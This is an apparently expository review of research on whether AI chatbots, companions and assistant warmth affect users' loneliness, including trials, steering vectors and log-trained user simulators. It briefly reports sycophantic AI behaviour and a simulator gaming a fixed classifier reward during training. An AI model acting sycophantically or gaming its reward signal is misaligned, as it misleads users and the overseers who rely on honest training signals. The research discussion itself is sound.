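| No AI assistant | +63% | +0.44 points | +38% | +0.61 points |

All of these results are statistically significant, and the study's main strength is that they are consistent across three very different groups. The percentages look alarming partly because lonely posts are rare. An increase of 0.58 percentage points is about one extra lonely post in every 170. Other results were mixed. For example, Replika users wrote more about other people and relationships, and whether their anxious language rose or fell depended on the comparison group and the method.

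Yuan and colleagues report an average change in lonely posts of just 0.03 among Replika users, against falls of 0.30 to 0.47 in the comparison groups. If these are year-to-year changes, as they appear to be, most of the "increase" among Replika users reflects the comparison groups writing less about loneliness.

Matching can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a Replika user writes several lonely posts every month, and the closest match among Alexa users is someone who normally writes none but wrote as many during a terrible year. The next year, the Alexa user will probably go back to writing none and the Replika user will probably still write several. This regression to the mean would make Replika users look lonelier than their matches even if Replika had no effect on them.

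The date of the "treatment" is also uncertain, because it is the day of someone's first post in a Replika forum, and they may have used the app for months by then. People might first post there because something has gone wrong in their lives or their relationship with the chatbot. People also discuss loneliness in these forums. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase a post by someone who has been losing friends and wonders whether Replika could help. By definition, nobody in the Replika group wrote such posts there before the treatment date. Unless the analysis excluded posts in these forums, joining one could increase a person's lonely posts without any change in how lonely they were.

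Even perfectly matching users on their text would leave out whatever they don't write about. Two users might post equally often, use the same words and send the same number of sad messages, while one lives with a partner and the other has just moved out. Age, income, illness and the number of friends someone sees each week appear in the records only if the person mentions them. Averages over the previous year also hide recent changes, so someone who was fine for eleven months and desperate in the twelfth can look the same as someone who was mildly low throughout.

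A simulator trained on logs has the same limitation, since it too has only what people type. If a user has begun to write about "my Replika", the simulator would be right to predict more messages expressing loneliness, but it could not determine how much of that increase was due to Replika.

### Events that change loneliness and use together

All three studies could still be confounded by events that make people lonelier and also lead them to use a chatbot. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a man who chose a Character.AI persona that reminded him of the girlfriend he had lost. His bereavement could explain both his chatbot use and any loneliness that followed. Comparing him with himself a year earlier wouldn't rule this out, because the bereavement would be one of the differences between the two times.

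Measuring chatbot use before loneliness doesn't solve this either. In an invented group of 1,000 people, 100 go through a break-up. Half of those 100 start using chatbots more. Four months later, 60% of the 100 are lonelier because they have lost touch with friends they shared with their partner. Among the other 900, 10% start using chatbots more and 20% are lonelier four months later. Chatbots affect no one's loneliness, so within each group, people whose use increased are no more likely to become lonelier than the rest. Even so, 34% of all the people whose use increased become lonelier, compared with 22% of everyone else. Break-ups cause the whole 12-point gap, even though use rises first and the comparison is about change within a person.

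Folk and Dunn did the most to address this. They asked about major events such as moving, breaking up, starting a steady relationship or having a child. Hedrih reports that they found these events weren't followed by more social chatbot use four months later. That is some evidence against the story in the example. But few people go through a break-up in any four-month period, so the study could have missed a real effect. People might also turn to a chatbot in the first few weeks and stop before the next survey. Slower changes, such as a lapsing friendship, are also hard to capture in a list of events.

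Zhang and colleagues controlled for whether people were single at the start of the year but not for whether they became single during it. Yuan and colleagues could account for a break-up only if it showed in a person's posts before they joined the forum. They argue that randomly assigning people to use AI companions would be neither practical nor ethical, although other researchers have since run such trials. The deactivation experiment instead asked people to stop.

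## Experiments that give or take away access to chatbots

Researchers can randomise access to chatbots by giving it to people who don't have it or taking it away from people who do. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, as a control, one day. They gave the control group a short break rather than none so that the two groups would be less likely to drop out at different rates or to guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

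Everyone in the experiment had used ChatGPT for at least a month and for at least 15 minutes a day, but few used it for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites during the break and checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from other devices.

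These are the differences between the 14-day group and the control group, in standard deviations:

| | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |

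The effect on loneliness is small. On the four-point scale of the four-week ChatGPT trial, a tenth of a standard deviation would be about 0.08 points. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and when a study finds an effect much smaller than it was designed to detect, the estimate is often too large. The team found no significant effect on mood, general well-being or time spent working.

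Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who ask an assistant for help have fewer reasons to talk to anyone else. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues during the break. But only 7.7% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, and 42.3% described little or no change in social life. They also found that people who socialised more in the first week were less lonely at the end, but they didn't randomise socialising, so this result is open to confounding. Someone who happened to make a friend in the first week would fit the pattern even if giving up ChatGPT had nothing to do with it.

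### Could something other than stopping explain the result?

Randomisation made the two groups alike at the start, but uneven dropout made them less so. By the last survey, 14% of the 14-day group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the control group. If giving up ChatGPT were a hardship, one would expect the reverse. The likely reason is that people in the 14-day group stood to receive an $80 bonus for complying, while those in the control group stood to receive $5.71.

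If the missing control participants were the ones with busy social lives, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was. By a rough calculation, about 37 more control participants would have stayed if both groups had dropped out at the same rate. To produce the whole effect of 0.10, those 37 would have had to end up about 0.74 standard deviations less lonely than the controls who stayed, after adjusting for their initial loneliness. That seems unlikely, so unequal dropout probably didn't create the estimate. But a gap of less than 0.1 standard deviations would be enough to push the p-value above 0.05, and a gap that small could easily exist.

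Zhao and colleagues tried to correct for dropout by giving more weight to participants who resembled those who left, and report that their estimates stayed similar in size and direction. The correction works only if the dropouts differed in ways that the surveys had recorded. They disclose that they had preregistered a comparison of the first and last surveys, but replaced it with a main analysis that uses every survey.

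Partial compliance is a smaller concern. Of the people who completed the last survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the control group kept to their assigned break. Zhao and colleagues compared people by the break they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it, which preserves the benefit of randomisation. The lapses probably made the estimated effect smaller. If stopping did nothing for the people who lapsed, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.12. Excluding the people who lapsed would be a mistake, because someone who opens ChatGPT on the fifth day may well be having a lonely week.

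Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone offered $80 to give up ChatGPT and then asked every day how many people they talked to can guess what the experiment is about. The experiment found no effect on mood or well-being, which counts against the idea that participants simply gave flattering answers. But two weeks after the break, the 14-day group reported in a follow-up survey that they spent 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the control group, while the ChatGPT usage records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference. The records may be too few and too variable to show a real change, and they don't cover other assistants. Participants may also have overestimated how much the break had changed them, and there are no records of loneliness to check their answers against.

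The payment probably had little effect on loneliness during the break, because participants got the bonus only if they completed it. The larger figure of 0.16 at follow-up needs care, because the payment could have cheered people up by then and only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. The two estimates are also too imprecise to show that the benefit grew.

The remaining problem is that Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This limits whom the result describes, though it doesn't bias the comparison, because they chose these people before randomising them. A man who talks to ChatGPT every night because he has nobody else might have refused the offer, and he is the user a developer would most want to know about. He might gain more than the participants did from being pushed towards other people, or he might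 just lose his only company.

### Heavy users did not gain more from stopping

If each extra hour with a chatbot made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most from giving it up. They did not (the coefficient for daily time was 0.002), though the data can't rule out a modest relationship in either direction. This makes the link between daily minutes and loneliness in the four-week trial harder to read as causal, and fits more easily with the view that lonelier people talk to chatbots for longer.

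The age of a person's account did matter (coefficient −0.109, p = 0.02). If that figure is per standard deviation, stopping reduced loneliness by about 0.2 among people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average, and hardly at all among those with accounts one standard deviation younger. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more. People who opened an account early may also differ from later users in age, jobs or friends, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

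### Giving people a companion

Guingrich and Graziano ran the opposite kind of experiment. They randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots of each session, and both groups completed their task on about 6.6 days a week. The trial avoids several of the problems above because compliance was high and only 15% of participants dropped out, at similar rates in both groups.

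The two groups showed no significant difference in loneliness or in social health, a broader scale that includes feelings of belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others. The analysis included only the 155 people who finished, about 78 in each group. A comparison of that size would usually detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If Replika had increased loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the deactivation effect, the trial would have had only about a one in ten chance of detecting the increase. The result is good evidence against a large effect in either direction but provides little evidence about a small one.

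The control task, word games, also involved typing alone on a phone or computer for ten minutes, so the comparison isolates the effects specific to a companion. If chatbots make people lonelier mainly by taking up time they would have spent with others, the games would have taken up the same time, and the trial would have shown no difference between the two tasks.

After one and two weeks, the Replika group did score higher on one scale, which Guingrich and Graziano call the desire to socially connect (1.95 against 1.46 out of 5 after the first week), but the difference was gone by the end. They describe this as a wish to connect with other people, which could be encouraging. But the items are about wanting or needing company, support or someone to talk to right now. A person might agree with them because they feel alone, so the finding could instead be slightly worrying.

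Participants' own accounts were also poor evidence of Replika's effects. Those who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had improved their relationships with friends and family, but their social health scores showed no corresponding pattern. A simulator trained on user testimonials would learn the first result but not the second.

Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept using Replika or playing word games. Only 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied had continued, compared with 40 of the 65 people who played word games. Participants were therefore selecting themselves into use after the randomised trial ended. Replika's conversation logs would have included everyone in the chatbot group during the three-week trial, but only the minority who wanted to continue a few weeks later.

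### Relief that fades by the next day

Other experiments have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute activity. Loneliness fell by about 7 points among people who talked to a chatbot and by about the same among those who chatted with another participant. It fell by 3 points among those who watched YouTube, which was not statistically significant, and rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. The groups had only 37 to 58 people each because about half of the recruits had failed a comprehension check.

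De Freitas and colleagues ran a longer study, which comes closer to measuring the delayed outcomes that matter here. They assigned some people to talk to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week, and others only to report how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each chat, and those who chatted were less lonely afterward than the control group.

The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next session. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among people with the companion. After chatting, those people scored about 5 points lower than the control group. That is roughly how much their loneliness dropped during each chat, so they must have begun each session about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. De Freitas interprets the result the same way in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*,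 where he says that the benefits don't accumulate across sessions. The abstract of the published version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) claims only "momentary reductions", which is more careful than the title.

Dropout was unequal here too, at 23% with the companion and 14% without, and the main analysis included only people who completed all seven days. Anyone who found the chats tedious could leave, so those who stayed may have enjoyed them more. De Freitas and colleagues got similar results when they included the dropouts and when they matched the groups on demographics.

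### A chatbot against another student

In the University of British Columbia (UBC) trial described earlier, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot, which did no better than keeping a journal. Without the journal group, the two per cent fall in loneliness among chatbot users might have been mistaken for a small benefit of the chatbot.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot, called Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and that students reported less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal. Students sent eight to ten messages a day to either kind of partner, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, thinks that Sam's users missed the chance to give support as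 well as receive it. Students did reciprocate more often with a person, but the trial didn't vary reciprocity separately, so Li's explanation remains a guess.

De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting seems more important, because a fellow first-year student can become a friend and might be in the canteen the next day. The trial is therefore a fair comparison of two things a university could offer its students, but a weaker test of whether a person's messages are better than a chatbot's. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, adds that university students have plenty of people around them, and that companions might do more for isolated groups such as elderly adults.

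### How all of these results can be true

The experiments gave different people different alternatives and measured their loneliness at different times:

| | Participants | Alternative to the chatbot | When loneliness was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Established ChatGPT users | Whatever people did without AI | Over two weeks, and two weeks later | Less lonely without AI |
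| Guingrich and Graziano | Adults given Replika | Word games | Weekly for three weeks | No significant difference |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults given a companion for a week | Only answering questions | Right after each chat | Less lonely with the companion |
| UBC | First-semester students given Sam | A fellow student, or a journal | After two weeks | Less lonely with a student; no difference from a journal |

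An invented example shows how a single chatbot could produce all four results. A woman's loneliness score is 40 in the evening, falls to 34 while she talks to a chatbot, and is back to 40 the next morning. Her score is also 40 the morning after she plays word games, but 36 the morning after she spends the evening with a friend. A researcher who asks her as soon as she closes the app will find that her loneliness fell by 6 points. One who asks the next morning will find that the chatbot did no better than word games and 4 points worse than the friend. If she then gives up the chatbot and spends a quarter of her free evenings with the friend, her average score falls by one point, and the researcher will conclude that stopping reduces loneliness.

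Taking a chatbot away from an established user is also not the reverse of giving one to a new user. After two years with ChatGPT, an accountant may have stopped asking the colleague at the next desk about spreadsheets, and would go back to asking her if he lost access. Somebody who installed a chatbot last week probably still asks a colleague, and that may take more than three weeks to change. The larger effect among people with older accounts is consistent with this, although no experiment has followed new users long enough to show this change.

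Part of the disagreement could be due to chance. The deactivation effect was small and only just significant, and the Replika trial was too small to detect an effect of that size, so those two results could differ even if the participants and the word games made no difference.

### Why the effect of access doesn't show which reply to give

These experiments estimate the difference between P(Y | do(access)) and P(Y | do(no access)), where Y is later loneliness. That difference doesn't determine how an assistant should answer, because a developer making that decision will give people access either way and needs to compare P(Y | do(access, warm replies)) with P(Y | do(access, plain replies)).

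For example, suppose 28% of people would be lonely next month without an assistant, and 30% would be lonely with one that gives half of them warm replies and the other half plain ones. Access then raises the risk of loneliness by 2 percentage points. The 30% could be the average of 27% after warm replies and 33% after plain ones, or the reverse. The developer should make the assistant warmer in the first case and plainer in the second, but an experiment that varies only access can't distinguish the two, however many people take part.

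This matters in practice under the explanation that Zhao and colleagues propose. If people become lonelier because they ask ChatGPT for a recipe when they would have phoned their mother, the harm is done before the assistant replies. A less warm reply wouldn't prompt the phone call. Zhao and colleagues sensibly recommend designing assistants that encourage contact with other people, but nobody in their experiment used such an assistant.

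In one of the short experiments, De Freitas and colleagues varied the assistant itself. People spent 15 minutes with either a caring companion or a formal assistant that avoided emotional responses, both running on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and by 2.1 with the assistant. This is evidence about how an assistant's manner affects people's feelings, but only at the end of a conversation. A developer who used those feelings as a training signal would be rewarding the relief that had gone by the next day in the week-long study. The two versions also differed in several ways, including their names and whether the screen showed "Jessie is writing" or a message about processing a request, so the result can't show which difference helped.

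A simulator fine-tuned on the deactivation experiment's surveys could learn some of the causal effects of taking a break from AI, at least for people who would accept $40 a week to take one. It could reasonably forecast what happens if an app suggests a two-week break. Conversation logs from the same experiment would be far less useful, because participants who complied with the 14-day break sent no messages during it.

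## The UK trial that varied how relationship-seeking the AI was

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking, and followed them for four weeks. Differences between the versions estimate P(Y | do(A)), where A is the assistant's general manner. A developer who has decided to offer an assistant and is choosing how it should behave would ask a simulator for something very close to this.

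Kirk and colleagues use "relationship-seeking" to describe an AI that jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have lived through things, tells the user more about itself over time and acts as though it cares how the relationship goes.

### How a steering vector works

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h stands for the activations and v for the vector, the later layers receive

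h + λv

where λ is a number the researchers choose. Kirk and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. Setting λ to +1 adds one copy of the vector and makes the model most relationship-seeking, −1 subtracts a copy and makes it most distant, and 0 leaves it alone. The other two versions used +0.5 and −0.5.

To find v, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, but one sought a relationship and the other avoided it. The researchers then adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

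The trial used steering rather than an instruction to "be friendly" because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked instructed models to be less friendly, the models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. Strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points. If participants could easily change the assistant's behavior, a lonely participant could persuade a distant assistant to be affectionate, and how the assistant treated people would again depend on how lonely they were. Comparing people by their assigned version would still be fair, but the versions would differ less than intended, so a real effect could go unnoticed. The unsteered model was as easy to sway as the instructed ones, so the main comparison leaves it out and compares the two positive versions with the two negative ones.

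The vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as friendliness. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its warmer assistants were probably also more agreeable.

### Liking less and wanting more

Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who began the conversations completed the final survey, and dropout didn't differ detectably between the versions.

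In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session with a randomly assigned version of the AI, and 1,303 of them answered a survey a month later. People were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so any comparison between the trials is observational.

These are the differences between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions in the four-week trial:

| | Difference | 95% interval, or p |
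|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Separation distress (0–100) | +6.04 | p < 0.001 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.05 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.06 |

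Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to have more. The two usually go together, but someone can keep opening an app they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the AI. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, meaning how sad people felt, at the end of each week, that their conversations were over.

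The gap in how much people liked the different versions narrowed over the month. In the first session the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions lost 0.17 points per session and the distant ones gained 0.19. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting no longer moved together, as happens in the early stages of dependence.

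The higher distress and the stronger intention to seek AI companionship are solid findings because both come from comparing randomly assigned groups. The evidence that wanting grew is weaker. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, so it may reflect sadness about the ending rather than dependence. The extra growth with warmer versions was only just significant (p = 0.045).

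The trial also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI. About 44% did so, but the rate didn't differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Many people with the most distant version also said goodbye, perhaps because they were curious how it would respond.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23.4% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. If they sorted people only by whether each trend went up or down, chance alone would put about a quarter of them in that group. The difference between versions is more informative. About one more person in 20 showed this pattern when the AI was relationship-seeking.

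### What a first-session rating misses

The warmer versions led by 11 points in ratings after the first conversation, but by an average of 7.4 points over the month. If both trends had continued, the lead would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions. First-session ratings therefore exaggerate how much people will enjoy a friendly assistant, although the warmer versions were still the favourites on the last day.

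The ratings are a much worse guide to health, because the versions people enjoyed more had no detectable health benefit. People felt 2.9 points more positive after talking to a relationship-seeking AI than to a distant one, but this advantage, like the one in engagement, shrank over the month. In the 15-minute experiment described earlier, a caring companion relieved loneliness much more than a formal assistant did, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* attributes such relief to people "feeling heard". Kirk and colleagues' participants felt about 10 points better understood by the warmer versions, but that feeling declined in every group, and fastest with the warmer versions, so relief that depends on it might fade too.

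Engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5, below the maximum warmth, and people liked the most effusive version less. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from different developers, the median model released in 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28. Making that model slightly warmer would move it towards the peak, but making it much warmer could move it past the peak. A simulator that had learned only that warmth increases attachment would get the effect of the second change wrong. The table above can't show what either change would do, because it compares the average of two warm versions with the average of two cold ones.

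### What happened to loneliness

Participants answered an eight-question loneliness scale before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined most of this scale with questions about contact with friends and family to make the social health score in the table, where higher is better. Given the interval, the warmer versions are unlikely to have worsened social health by more than about 0.04 standard deviations compared with the distant ones. This limit is much tighter than the one from the Replika trial, and smaller than the 0.10 effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI.

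The combined score is less sensitive to loneliness than a separate loneliness score would be. If people grew lonelier but saw their friends as often as before, the score would fall by less than their loneliness rose. Some of the loneliness questions also counted mainly towards emotional health. So the result is good evidence against the AI's manner having a large effect on loneliness at this amount of use, but it could still have a small one.

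The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations worse than those assigned to politics (interval 0.02 to 0.17). Selection can't explain this gap, because topics were assigned at random. Kirk and colleagues think the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something better, because people who discussed politics ended up with better emotional health than those in the single-session trial, while people who discussed emotions ended up about the same. That explanation relies on comparing the two trials, and people weren't randomly assigned between them.

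People who began with worse social health found the AI less engaging, yet expressed more desire for AI companionship at the end. Kirk and colleagues list lonelier users among those with "heightened susceptibility" to AI's influence. But these results compare lonely people with less lonely people across all the versions, so they could reflect selection into use. Testing whether warmth affects lonely people differently requires comparing its effect in the two groups. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether personal characteristics changed the effect of a relationship-seeking AI combined with emotional conversations, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction was so strict that the tests could easily have missed moderate differences.

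### Agreement without the extra warmth

Because the steering vector probably made the AI both friendlier and more agreeable, the trial can't show which of the two caused its effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, varied agreement by itself. They used GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and style in every version. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one took no side, and in two of the five studies a challenging one argued back. Only some of the studies randomised the AI's manner:

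| Study | People | What the researchers randomised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Whether people rated the support they wanted from a person or from an AI | They wanted more emotional support from people |
| 2 | 391 | Sycophantic or neutral AI, for one conversation | The sycophantic AI seemed more emotionally supportive |
| 3 | 592 | Sycophantic or neutral AI, for one conversation | After the sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to be understood by someone close (0.18 standard deviations) |
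| 4 | 1,364 | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI, for three weeks | People were less satisfied with their social interactions after the sycophantic AI than after the neutral one (0.20 standard deviations) |
| 5 | 500 | The order in which people tried all three versions | 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI |

The paper's title combines two of these results. The finding about satisfaction comes from repeated use, but the finding about effort comes from a single conversation. That finding is about how hard people expected a talk with a friend, partner or relative to be, and nobody measured how hard those talks actually were.

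In that three-week study, average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic AI and 5.70 with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. There was no significant difference in how understood people felt by other people, which was one of the primary outcomes, or in time spent with others. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that agreement would matter, and the effect might be smaller in everyday use.

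Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction fell because the AI came to seem almost as understanding as the people in participants' lives. Their evidence is that satisfaction tracked the gap between how understood participants felt by other people and how understood they felt by the AI. But the experiment didn't randomise that gap, which depends partly on how understood participants felt by other people. Someone who has just argued with her sister will feel less understood by people and less satisfied with her social life, whatever the AI told her. How understood participants felt by the AI didn't explain the fall by itself.

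Ibrahim and colleagues found that agreement made people less satisfied with their social lives, but Kirk and colleagues' warmer and probably more agreeable models left social health unchanged. The results might differ because satisfaction with recent conversations shifts more easily than loneliness or the number of friends a person has, or one of them could be due to chance. Neither study shows which explanation is right. Like Kirk and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that isolated people responded differently, since the strength of people's social networks made no significant difference to the effects on the primary outcomes.

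The fifth study shows how selection could affect an assistant's manner as well as how much people use it. After three exchanges with each version, a majority of participants preferred the sycophantic AI, mainly because they felt it understood them best. If people can choose an agreeable assistant, or get one by asking for sympathy, the agreeable replies in conversation records will mostly be to people who wanted them.

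### When people choose how long to talk

Kirk and colleagues set the length of the conversations as well as the AI's manner. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it rules out one of the likeliest ways a friendly assistant could make people lonelier, which is by getting them to talk to it for longer. Suppose a warm assistant does no harm in ten minutes but is pleasant enough that a student talks to it for two hours instead of having dinner with her flatmates. The assistant's manner would then have made her lonelier, but a trial that ends each conversation after ten minutes would not detect this. The higher separation distress and stronger wish for AI companionship make this possibility worth taking seriously. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, where people could keep talking, those assigned the engaging voice talked for longer than those assigned text.

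Heavy companion use also differs from a daily task. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users often had several purposes at once, such as company and entertainment, while the participants in these trials were paid to discuss topics from a list. A sample that mirrors the general population will contain few people with severe, long-lasting loneliness. If a warm assistant made 5% of people lonelier by half a standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would change by 0.025 standard deviations, well within Kirk and colleagues' interval. Three or four weeks is also too short to show whether friendships lapse.

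The two trials also cannot show which reply to give on a particular evening. Kirk and colleagues steered every reply in their warmest version towards warmth, whether the user was cheerful, bored or grieving. A real assistant can be brisk about a spreadsheet and gentle about a bereavement, which might have quite a different effect from constant warmth.

The single-session trial comes closest to testing the effect of one reply. How relationship-seeking the AI was in that session had no detectable effect on people's social health or interest in AI companionship a month later. A single message would presumably have even less effect. If it changed loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations, a simple two-group trial would need about 300,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the change, and a developer would have to repeat the trial for every kind of reply they wanted to compare.

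## Simulators trained on records of real conversations

A developer who can't recruit 300,000 people to compare two replies may still have records of millions of conversations in which people reacted to replies. Fine-tuning a language model on the users' side of those records produces a log-trained simulator. The training adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to whatever the real user wrote next. If c(t) is the conversation up to and including the assistant's latest reply, and u(t+1) is the user's next message, the aim is to make this sum as large as possible over all the logged conversations:

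Σ log P(u(t+1) | c(t))

A simulator that perfectly met its training objective would predict what people type as well as anyone could from the conversation alone. That objective does not measure how those people feel a month later.

### How UserLM learned to write like a user

Naous and colleagues trained their simulator, UserLM, on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 English conversations, of which they used 343,951 for training. They kept all of a user's conversations together, so nobody in the test set also appeared in the training set. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples, one for each message and one for the user's decision to leave, which the model outputs as a special marker.

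A simulator that can only continue a conversation is hard to steer towards a task. GPT-4o therefore summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, and UserLM receives this summary, called the intent, before it writes the first message. The summaries are deliberately vague, because a detailed one would leave the simulator little to do except repeat it.

On held-out conversations UserLM had a perplexity of 4.33, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four or five equally likely pieces of text at each step. A similar-sized Llama assistant playing a user had a perplexity of 21.40. Naous and colleagues also ran six tests of behaviour:

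| | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the intent | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending conversations at the right point (F1 score, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Looks human to an AI-text detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the role of user | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Sticks to the intent when the assistant suggests something else | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

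In a further test on 65 maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, and they may be right, but no real people attempted the tasks. UserLM also conveyed only about 76% of the task information, compared with about 85% for the prompted simulators, so missing information may have caused some of the failures.

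### Do better simulated users make better assistants?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judged simulators by the assistants they help to train. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on WildChat to make a simulator called SFTUser. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller assistant, each against a different simulator, with other language models scoring the conversations. Finally, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

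People preferred the assistant trained with SFTUser in 58.1% of comparisons with the original assistant and in 57.3% of comparisons with an assistant trained against a model that had only been told to act as a user. The latter did no better than the original (50.6%). Only the simulator differed between the training runs, so this is good evidence that a simulator learns something useful from real conversations. It doesn't show that SFTUser reacts correctly to any particular reply, because practice with vague and changeable users might improve an assistant even if their reactions to warmth were wrong. People also judged the replies immediately, as in ordinary assistant training.

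Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix the tendency of log-trained simulators to forget what they came for. They filtered a larger release of WildChat down to 199,249 conversations and used most of these to fine-tune their simulator, UserLM-2.0. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward for each simulated conversation:

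reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies the intent, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task that the user conveyed. Termination is a small bonus if the user leaves after conveying everything, or a small penalty if it leaves sooner. Naturalness is 1 if a classifier labels the conversation as real. Gul and colleagues retrained this classifier every 25 steps because, with a fixed classifier, the simulator soon settled into a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that the classifier labeled as real.

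A conversation counted as valid if it met the quality standard, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the task and seemed natural. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for SFTUser and 80.2% for real users. But a conversation had to pass only one of three detectors to count as natural. The strictest detector, trained separately for each simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% chance of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning.

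The reward also differs from the original objective in ways that matter for studying the effects of replies. The naturalness classifier takes the intent and the user's messages as input but not the assistant's replies, because including them made simulated conversations too easy to detect. It therefore can't directly assess whether a message is a sensible reaction to the previous reply. The termination penalty also encourages simulated users to continue even when a real person would have left, fed up with the assistant.

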